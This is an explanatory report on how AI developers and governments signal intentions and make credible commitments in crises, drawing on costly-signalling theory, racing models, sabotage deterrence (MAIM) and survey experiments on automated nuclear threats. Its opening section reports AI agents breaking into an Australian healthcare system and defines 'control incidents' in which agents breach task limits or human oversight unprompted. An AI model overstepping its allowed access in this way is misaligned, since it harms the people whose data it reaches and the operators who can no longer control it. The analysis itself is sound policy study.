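# Signalling and commitment by AI developers and governments in crises

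## What signals and commitments are, and who sends them in an AI crisis

In the study of crises, a signal is a statement or act meant to change what another party believes about the sender's capability, intention or resolve. A commitment is a pledge about what the sender will or will not do in the future. Governments have long sent both to their rivals, and so now do developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that Australia's government disclosed a break-in to its healthcare system in September 2026. AI agents (programs that carry out online tasks without step-by-step instruction) had entered the system in June and nearly reached private medical records. The agents belonged to the American developer OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said they had taken actions the company did not intend.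 Australia is a US ally, but if an American developer's agents break into a Chinese system next, the US government will have to persuade China's government that nobody ordered it.

A government that says only "it was an accident" is unlikely to convince the other side. Chinese officials do not know what orders American officials gave, and a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Channel 4 News that when two countries trust each other so little, people cannot tell a fault in the model from a deliberate act. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary guidance of 16 October 2026 in which three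 US agencies call such an event a "control incident". They define it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, with no operator or adversary directing it. But a foreign government sees the intrusion and not the instructions behind it, so it still cannot tell whether the label applies.

In an AI incident, the sender of a signal may not know the truth, whereas the usual account of signalling assumes a sender who knows it and may be hiding it. OpenAI discovered the June break-in only in August. No US federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Officials in Washington could therefore sincerely say that they had ordered nothing and still not know who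 or what had directed the agents.

A statement is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it or by breaking it. A costly signal is a statement or act that makes the sender lose something, either immediately or if it fails to follow through. Credibility is how much others expect the sender to do what it said. The blogger Yvain's definition, reproduced in GreaterWrong's *Signaling*, gives a useful test. An action is a signal if the sender is more likely to take it, or loses less by taking it, when the information is true than when it is false. Saying "It was an accident" fails this test. Handing over the agents' complete logs might pass, since a real attacker would have more to fear from their contents, but might also forge them.

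Resolve is the willingness to carry out a threat or promise. In a crisis, it can matter more than capability. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who think President Kennedy's main question during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was how far the Soviet Union would go, and that the number of missiles in Cuba was secondary.

Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from doing something, while compellence uses one to make someone do or undo something. A government that warns it will treat any AI intrusion into its power grid as an attack is trying to deter. If it demands that a foreign developer shut down a particular agent by midnight, it is trying to compel. Thomas Schelling, the economist who drew the distinction, thought compellence was usually harder because the target has to give way visibly. Both kinds of threat also need an assurance,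 because the target must believe that complying will spare it the punishment.

Signals and commitments overlap, and writers often treat them as the same thing. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with separating them. A signal in the narrow sense reveals something already true of the sender, such as that it cares enough to spend money. A commitment changes what the sender will later want to do by making one of its options less attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes the same distinction in discussing how the United States could reassure rivals that fear its AI. The United States could convey information about its aims, or it could change its future options so that aggression no longer benefits it or is no longer possible. The distinction matters for AI because a developer's or government's aims may change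 along with its leadership, and evidence of good intentions today does not bind later leaders.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and by whether the size of the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. These two properties give four combinations, so Quek added two more kinds, instalment costs and reducible costs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four kinds to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*.

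Quek explained the four kinds of signal to survey respondents with a numerical example, in which a country threatens war and the cost is up to 10 points. The table uses the 10-point version and adds an AI example of each kind from CSET.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Total cost if it keeps its word | Total cost if it breaks its word | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | 0 | 10 | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
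| Sunk costs | Now | 10 | 10 | Large investments in testbeds and other testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | 10 | 10 | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | 0 (10 paid, 10 recovered) | 10 | Investment in more interpretable models |

A sender that breaks its word loses 10 points under tying hands and reducible costs, and nothing extra under the other two types. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down, so the definition strictly covers only half of CSET's own typology. The broader wording given earlier, "at once or if it fails to follow through", covers all four types.

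A developer that publicly promises to test every model before release and then skips the tests can incur an audience cost, which is the penalty that voters, allies, staff or customers impose on a leader or firm for breaking a public commitment. The developer incurs this cost only if its audience finds out and cares. A government that spends heavily on testbeds and then ignores the results loses nothing further, because the money is a sunk cost, gone whether or not the government uses the results. The receiver can learn from a sunk cost only through the sender's willingness to pay it, so it has to ask whether an insincere sender would have paid just as willingly.

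Instalment costs are trickier because only some of them bind the sender. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and decades of upkeep are the instalments. The instalments bind the sender irrevocably if, say, dismantling the base would cost more than running it. If the sender can stop paying, it needs some tied-hands arrangement to make the future payments believable. Chip accounting looks like this weaker sort. A data-centre operator that switches the tools off saves money and loses only the trust that its earlier payments earned, unless a contract or a law adds a penalty.

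Reducible costs work like a deposit. Quek gives the example of a state that builds bomb shelters. It pays for them now but recovers part of the expense through lighter losses if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Kennedy's evacuation of military dependents from the Guantánamo base in October 1962 is another example. A developer's investment in interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can inspect, seems to work the same way. The developer earns back the investment for as long as it keeps building such models, and writes it off if it returns to opaque ones. Patell and Guest offer a clearer but hypothetical example, in which the United States would place assets in escrow, recover them if it kept a pledge of restraint and forfeit them if it broke the pledge. They concede that this is not a normal policy tool.

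Most real signals combine more than one of these kinds. A testing facility is a sunk cost to build and an instalment cost to staff, and a minister who opens it by promising never to release an untested model also ties the government's hands. Such signals persuade a rival only if a bluffer would lose too much by copying them.

### Who signals to whom

Developers signal to governments when they report an incident, describe what a model can do or promise to withhold it. Governments differ in their ability to check these signals. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US agency for testing AI at 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. An agency that cannot run its own tests has to rely more on what the developer tells it. In China the state has ample authority over its companies, but many of the most technically skilled people work in research institutes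 that have no right to demand access to a developer's models.

Governments signal back to developers with threats, demands and hints. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, phoned Altman to complain about the break-in, and Channel 4 News asked what else he could have done. The Chinese government has more power over its own developers. It sent officials from its internet regulator and its planning commission to discuss possible limits on the release of the most advanced models. Developers can learn a lot from such a visit before anyone has drafted a rule.

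Rival developers typically promise each other to slow down or withhold a model if the others do the same. Each would gain if the others believed its promise and stopped while it carried on. The public receives incident reports, safety documents and apologies, and is the audience least able to check them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a study of how companies signal good intent, also includes individual workers, universities and think tanks in the signalling system, since calls for transparency and companies' visible products act as signals throughout it.

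Governments signal to one another what their developers' AI systems have done and what they themselves will allow. Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, but CSET observes that far more parties now shape what the other side hears. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up an incident channel through which their governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the agreement's text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. The second question is more awkward because the person on the American end may know only what a company has chosen to pass on.

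### Capability, intention and restraint

A message sent by any of these routes can be about capability ("our model can do this"), intention ("we will do this") or restraint ("we will not do this"). Senders are tempted to misstate each of these in a different direction.

Whether developers and governments have reason to exaggerate or understate an AI system's capability depends on the audience. A developer has reason to exaggerate to investors and customers, and a government to a rival it hopes to deter. Both have reason to understate it to a regulator who might block the system or an adversary who might strike first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest argue that if adversaries perceive American AI as a severe enough threat, the risk of extreme preventive action may rise even if the feared capability is technically impossible. A developer's exaggerated claims to investors may therefore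 also alarm foreign defence ministries.

When a sender states its intentions, it has a reason to sound tougher than it is. A government can gain by threatening a penalty it would be reluctant to impose, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. A sender can also have a reason to overstate its restraint. Patell and Guest point out that a state on course for a decisive lead wants to look restrained whether or not it is, since in either case it wants to avoid a preventive war. Restraint is also hard to prove, because a rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows of cannot or will not help to attack it, and that no others are hidden.

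One act can send several of these messages at once. On 7 April 2026 the developer Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic judged the model's cyber abilities too advanced for broad release and gave access to a selected group of technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic was both claiming a capability and showing restraint. It gave up some sales by holding the model back, which makes the claim more credible. But the decision also advertised the model effectively, and outsiders could not easily separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

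### How sincere signals miscarry

A sender usually has more than one audience. President Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" encourages American developers, but it also makes any American promise to hold back less credible in Beijing. Warnings can have the same problem. Channel 4 News reports that many in China regard American executives' talk of human extinction as self-serving and as an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave them more reason for suspicion when he combined his latest warning with a plea to keep restricting chip sales to China. Even if Amodei was sincere, listeners who stand to lose from his advice will discount his warning.

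Foreigners may also assume that a private company speaks for its state. When DeepMind, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power, according to a study by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite. The interests of a company and its government often diverge, and lost revenue may matter much more to a developer than to a general. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes pairing public and private messages as a potentially powerful signal. By the same logic, if a company boasts while its government reassures, the rival has to decide which one to believe.

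The effect of a signal also depends on who receives it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) asked members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to judge costly signals and found that they differed considerably in how credible they found them. Their judgments varied with their foreign-policy dispositions, not their military or political experience. The same deposit or pledge may therefore convince one official and not another. Just Security notes that people are also quick to see intention where there is none, and silence makes this more likely. OpenAI's agents entered the Australian system in June, and the Australian government heard of it in September. OpenAI had not known for most of that time, but to outsiders such a long delay looks much like concealment.

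## What theory says makes a signal believable

A threat usually hurts the party that carries it out, so its target has reason to doubt it. Promises have a similar weakness, because once the other side has done its part, the promiser often gains nothing more by keeping its word. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a party can overcome both problems by giving up some of its freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that sees the bridge burn will expect it to fight. The enemy has to see this before deciding whether to attack, because otherwise the army gives up its retreat without influencing that decision.

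To show how a promise can be made believable, Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The kidnapper can't trust the victim's promise to stay silent, but if the victim confesses to a crime of his own, the kidnapper can threaten to reveal it and so can safely let him go. The escrow that Patell and Guest imagine would give rivals similar leverage over the United States.

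Some threats are so terrible that few people would believe a government would carry them out deliberately, such as starting a nuclear war over a minor dispute. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener takes steps that make a war more likely to start by accident or loss of control, and keeps the risk up until the other side gives way. Suppose a government would lose 100 points in a war and gain 4 from winning the dispute. It would never choose the war, but it might accept a 2% risk of one, which is an expected loss of 2 points. The outcome of the crisis then depends on which side will tolerate more risk. A government that let automated weapons retaliate without human approval would be making this kind of threat, and researchers have used survey experiments to test whether people find it more believable. The method only works if the danger is real,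 so governments that use it often enough will sometimes bring about the disaster.

### Sunk costs and audience costs in numbers

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, used a game model to compare two kinds of signal, sinking costs and tying hands. He found that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either, and that they do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A small example shows why, and when leaders would bluff.

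In a simple model, a state holds something that a challenger wants. Keeping it unchallenged is worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to an unresolved one. Fighting is worth 2 to a resolved state and -3 to an unresolved one, and backing down is worth 0 to either. A resolved state therefore fights if attacked, and an unresolved one backs down. Challengers cannot see which kind of state they face. Of these challengers, 60% attack regardless of what they see, and the other 40% attack only if they think the state is unresolved.

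Suppose first that the state can pay a sunk cost, such as the price of a large military exercise, and that challengers assume a state is unresolved if it doesn't pay. A state that doesn't pay is certain to be attacked, so it gets 2 if it is resolved and 0 if it is not. A state that pays and convinces the challengers keeps the object 40% of the time.

- The unresolved state gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, minus the cost. It has no reason to copy the signal if the cost is at least 1.6.
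- The resolved state gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, minus the cost. It prefers this to 2 as long as the cost is no more than 3.2.

A sunk cost between 1.6 and 3.2 therefore separates the two types, because only the resolved state will incur it, and challengers are right to believe that state. At the lowest cost in this range, the resolved state ends up with 3.6.

If the state instead makes a public pledge to fight, it incurs an audience cost only if someone attacks and it backs down. An unresolved state that bluffs expects 1.6 minus 0.6 times the audience cost, which falls to zero when the audience cost is about 2.67. This is higher than the sunk-cost threshold of 1.6 because the bluffer incurs the audience cost only in the 60% of cases where someone attacks. The resolved state never backs down, so it keeps the full 5.2. Tying hands therefore beats sinking costs when the audience cost is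 large enough.

If the audience cost is only 1, an unresolved state would gain 1.6 - 0.6 = 1 from a bluff that everyone believed. Unresolved states will therefore bluff, and challengers will start to doubt the pledge. If resolved states are rare enough, the pledge ends up deterring only 20% of challengers, because at that rate a bluffer expects to gain 0.8 and lose 0.8. The resolved state now gets 3.6, no more than it would have kept after the sunk cost of 1.6, and it has to fight 80% of the time instead of 60%.

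Large audience costs carry a different danger. Once the cost reaches 3, an unresolved state that has made the pledge would rather fight than back down. Whether it makes the pledge in the first place depends on how many challengers it can deter:

| | 60% of challengers undeterrable | 20% of challengers undeterrable |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost that separates the types | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 6.4 |
| Unresolved state's payoff from pledging and then fighting | -0.2 | 2.6 |
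| What it does when the audience cost is 3 or more | Stays silent and backs down | Pledges and fights |

In the right-hand column, the pledge creates resolve but doesn't help challengers work out which kind of state they face. Deterrable challengers stay away from every state, but states that would otherwise have conceded now fight undeterrable ones. If half of all states would be resolved without the pledge, it doubles the chance of war from 10% to 20%.

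Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army both costs money whatever happens and ties the state's hands by raising its chance of winning a war. States can bluff in equilibrium in his model, unlike in Fearon's pure cases.

### Committing to a rule for signalling

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose a different kind of commitment. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a public rule specifying what costly act it will take if it turns out to be resolved and what it will do if it turns out not to be. The state remains free to fight or back down, but it can no longer choose how to signal.

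In the sunk-cost example, the resolved state had to pay 1.6 because a smaller payment would have tempted the unresolved state to copy it. If the rule binds, the unresolved state can't copy, so the resolved state needs only the cheapest act that observers can tell apart from the unresolved state's. If that act costs 0.1, the resolved state pays 0.1 instead of 1.6.

The state can save even more by having the less likely type pay. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the state will be resolved. If the resolved type pays 0.1, the expected cost is 0.08. If the unresolved type pays it, the expected cost is 0.02. The best rule is then for a resolved state to do nothing and an unresolved one to spend the money. Sawada and colleagues call this a "reversal of meaning", because spending now reveals weakness.

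An unresolved state has a strong reason to break such a rule, since obeying it means accepting a loss to reveal that it will give way. The scheme therefore depends on who enforces the rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws that executive agencies must follow, or algorithms that assess the state's resolve and act on it automatically. They see a basis for this in existing plans such as DEFCON, the US system that matches levels of threat to levels of military readiness. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice at once if US forces relaxed it. But a readiness system that responds to threats is very different from a law that makes a government reveal its own lack of resolve. The model also assumes that a state gains on average from revealing whether it is resolved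 instead of keeping challengers guessing. Sawada and colleagues leave rules that a government can quietly override to later work.

A legal duty to report AI incidents would resemble the reversed rule. Most of the time a developer would have nothing to report, and a regulator could take its silence as a sign that no incident had occurred. Reports would be rare and informative, and would take little effort to make. Without an enforced duty, a developer can stay silent whether or not it has had an incident, so a regulator learns very little from its silence.

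### Are audience costs large enough?

Sawada and colleagues find that a state does better with sufficiently large audience costs than with even their improved version of sunk costs. Their version is better when audience costs are too small to stop bluffing, so the choice between the two depends largely on how large audience costs usually are.

Political scientists disagree about audience costs. Sawada and colleagues cite a long line of work that finds evidence consistent with them, including Michael Tomz's 2007 experiments and research on authoritarian governments. They judge that there is weaker evidence that these costs are typically large enough to commit a leader. For the sceptical view, they cite Marc Trachtenberg's historical analysis and an article by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard that describes the cost of empty threats as "a penny, not a pound".

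The two camps may both be right. An experiment can show that citizens think less of a leader who backs down without showing that the leader loses enough to behave differently. In the worked example, an audience cost of 1 is real but too small to stop the bluffing. A somewhat larger penalty can even make things worse. If both types still make the pledge, it is no more informative than before, and the unresolved state loses more when it retreats.

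### A developer's promise to pause

Some developers have promised to stop training their models if one of them crosses a stated danger level. Such a promise is an attempt by the developer to tie its own hands, so it works only if breaking it would harm the developer more than continuing to train would benefit it.

It is not obvious who would punish a developer for breaking a public promise. Customers may prefer the better model that results from the breach, and investors may prefer the revenue. Staff can resign, which hurts the developer if they are hard to replace. Regulators and courts can punish a breach only if a law or contract gives them something to enforce. If everyone who hears a promise would benefit from its breach, the promise is close to cheap talk, however publicly the developer makes it.

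The audience also has to notice a breach. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. Developers train and use models internally before they release them, so a breach may stay hidden for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this delay in a race between AI firms that have agreed to slow down. A longer delay before rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities lets the firm build a larger lead before they respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside the developer, could shorten the delay if it is free to tell others what it sees.

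Many promises need an exit clause. A developer might say that it will pause unless a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Without such a clause, a sincere developer may refuse to sign because the promise could trap it in a bad position. But an insincere developer can also sign, planning to use the exit. If the developer decides whether the condition holds, its audience can't distinguish a breach from a legitimate exit and doesn't know whether to punish it. An exit clause weakens a promise's credibility much less if it names a measurable trigger and lets an outsider judge whether that trigger has been met.

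A conditional promise ("we will pause if our rivals do") removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but whether it removes the temptation to cheat depends on the payoffs. In a game in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), each side gets 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If mutual restraint is worth less than 3, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the temptation remains unless cheaters face punishment later. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing alone is less valuable than advocates of racing think, partly because a hasty race could end with nobody in control of the AI. If mutual restraint is worth as much as racing alone, a side gains nothing by racing when its rival holds back.

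However, at exact equality, any doubt that the rival will hold back still makes racing the better choice. Suppose instead that mutual restraint is worth 4. A developer that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 4*q* from restraint and 3*q* + (1 - *q*) from racing, so restraint is better only if *q* is above one half. Neither side then wants to cheat a partner that is really holding back, but each needs to believe that the other is more likely than not to hold back, and inspections can supply that belief in a way that repeated assurances cannot.

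*The IAEA Solution* analyses a conditional promise in which the competitor that is behind gives up work on one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, because the laggard stops receiving discoveries if it cheats and rejoins the race if the leader stops sharing.

### When revealing a capability makes a race more dangerous

Better information may not be an advantage in a race where competitors can gain speed by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each have some level of capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. Enmity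 measures how much a team minds losing to another team that succeeds, and at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as the disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- about 42% if both teams know both

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a team that sees a rival just behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. When capabilities are private, only teams that know they are weak take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. But private information can still be riskier. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is about 56% when capabilities are private and about 42% when they are public.

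In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a "decisiveness" parameter, which measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners against a close rival, and openness mainly reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart.

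Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would conclude that they were hopelessly behind and give up. The United States could not check the claim but feared it was true, so it built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. They suggest that the Americans might have taken fewer risks if the Soviets had really had the lead and proved it.

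The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 left nobody in doubt that the gap was small. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the authors chose them to fit its four combinations of large or small gap and public or private information.

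In the models, an honest signal is not necessarily a safe one. If a developer or government gives a verified demonstration of what its AI can do, rivals are more likely to believe it than a boast. The demonstration may calm a rival that learns it is far behind, but it may provoke one that learns it is nearly level. This matters most if both sides think a small lead will decide everything, as many participants in the AI race say they do.

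### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten one another's most advanced AI projects. They worry that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one state dominate the rest. They argue that rivals would sabotage a project to build it before it succeeded, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking data centres, and that fear of sabotage could restrain every state. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

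For MAIM to work, the target must believe that the threatener can see what it is doing, can damage it, would really do so, and will leave it alone if it complies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them.

The line that triggers sabotage is hard to define. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observes that automation increases by degrees, so a developer could advance gradually without giving its rival a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have said that a sufficiently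 destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. That is weak evidence, since a rival may have had no wish to attack the grid in peacetime, whereas every AI competitor has a constant reason to move closer to the line.

Speed makes this worse. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, argues that recursive AI self-improvement could finish in days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that with enough transparency states could agree on earlier red lines. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that there is some level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

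Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a more basic objection. A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well race and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because it would push states away from the riskiest methods and make them spend money on protecting their data centres. This answer works if the threatener allows some slower kind of development that the target can keep by complying, but not if it demands a complete stop.

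Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Delaney doubt that a victim of sabotage could reliably tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the victim doesn't need to, since sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone knows the culprit. But they also want early, mild sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack does this poorly, because the victim may mistake it for a technical fault, or may realise it was attacked without knowing which of its activities was the reason. To use sabotage as a signal, a state has to let the victim work out who did it, and so risks retaliation.

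Gradually escalating attacks could still show resolve better than words. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might dismiss another one. A real cyberattack is harder to dismiss, partly because it uses up a secret way into the rival's network. But the United States could also publicly commit to severe retaliation, as Delaney suggests for those who prefer American racing to MAIM. If both governments made such commitments, each would find it hard to back down, and the worked example shows how this can produce wars that neither side would otherwise have fought.

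Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three probabilities: 70% that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60% that it will then resort to sabotage, and 60% that the United States will back down. The numbers are his personal judgements, but the breakdown shows three points at which the threat can fail.

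A believable American promise of restraint would reduce China's reason to attack. Delaney finds such a promise hard to imagine, because a state with overwhelming power would no longer face the pressures that normally make governments keep their word. He suggests that the United States could write into its AI models' governing rules that they must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. Like burning a bridge in Schelling's account of commitment, this would remove the option of going back, but China would have to inspect the models to confirm that the safeguard was in place.

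## Survey experiments on threats and advice that come from machines

A government can also give up the option of backing down by handing the decision to a computer. The Soviet Union partly did this during the Cold War with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. As Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It would then test its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. The system may still be active in some form.

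Dead Hand committed the Soviet Union to retaliate even if an American first strike killed the people who would have given the order. A human still had to launch the weapons, but that person's country would already have been hit, leaving little to save by holding back. A fully automated system would remove that person too. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this could make even an aggressor's nuclear threats believable, because a computer would not hold back from carrying out a suicidal threat unless someone had programmed it to.

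### The Estonia experiments

There is no historical data on automated nuclear coercion, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied it with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that Putin gave the order. Respondents who read the automated version are also told that the launch system is on.

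Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, as a measure of the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for British forces crossing it, which measures whether the threat works.

The survey of 800 citizens stated that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cut this wording from the two later surveys because they worried that it made an effect easier to find, since a real system might have an override. Each citizen read one of the two threats, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows how answers differed when the threat was automated.

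| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 percentage points | Significantly higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Strong opposition up from 10.9% to 20% | No significant change | Support down about 9 points |
| Perceived risk that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | Up over 13 points | Significantly higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

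Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both surveys, but its effect on their willingness to fight was less certain. In the 2023 survey, support for crossing the line was between 42% and 47% in both versions. Automation raised strong opposition by about nine points but lowered support by at most five, so part of the change was in how firmly people opposed crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more, but they found no significant effects. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

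*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also reports how people reacted to a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. In the first survey, after the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. The explicit threat also lowered support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%. Putin could therefore gain a good deal of credibility by making his threat explicit, without delegating anything to a machine.

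How much automation added to the threat's effect depends on how the MPs' answers are measured. On a seven-point scale, opposition to crossing the line was 0.39 points higher with the explicit human-controlled threat than with the vague warning, and automation added only another 0.18. But when answers are divided into support for crossing the line and no support, automation accounts for about 9 of the 13 percentage points by which support fell. Those 9 points represent only about ten MPs, so although the result is statistically significant, a handful of different answers would change it noticeably.

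### Why fear of accidents matters

Automation may weaken the assurance that a target will be safe if it complies. In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised the perceived chance of accidental use by over 13 points if NATO did not. Taken at face value, these answers mean that the automated threat increased the perceived danger without making compliance seem any safer relative to defiance.

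On average, the MPs put the risk of nuclear use about 12 points higher if NATO crossed a human-controlled line than if it complied. The gap was about 11 points when the line was automated. If the MPs were only comparing these risks, automation should not have made them more willing to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself push a target to give way. That would make sense if giving way ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off. But Russia doesn't promise this in the scenario, and a threatener would have to promise it to benefit from the fear of accidents. Otherwise the target may reasonably prefer to destroy the system or help Estonia anyway.

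Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs became more willing to back down without finding the automated threat more credible. The first is that MPs were less certain about the risk. An MP might put it at 39% in both cases but feel much less sure of that number when a computer is in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. However, a person who weighs only expected losses should treat both estimates alike, so this explanation only works if MPs dislike not knowing the odds or focus on the worst outcome whatever its probability.

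The second explanation is that MPs could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented doomsday machine. Automation would then work by reducing the audience cost the *target* would face for breaking its promise to defend Estonia. If so, the advantage might shrink once such machines were no longer new. The survey had no questions about how sure MPs were of their estimates or how they would defend their choice to voters, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

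### A machine that everyone knows is on

All three experiments tell respondents that intelligence agencies have confirmed the threat. This lets Schwartz and Horowitz compare strong versions of a human-controlled threat and an automated one, but it removes the hardest part of the signalling problem. In a real crisis, NATO would have to decide whether to believe Russia's announcement that it had switched on an automated launch system.

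There are good reasons to doubt a government that says it has automated its threats. Leaders dislike giving up control, and if automation helps them win disputes, they can try to get the same benefit by pretending to automate. In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a government would be very unlikely to share the system's source code, because its enemies might find a weakness in it. A government could also demonstrate a real system but keep a secret override, which would let it back down even though the demonstration would look the same from outside.

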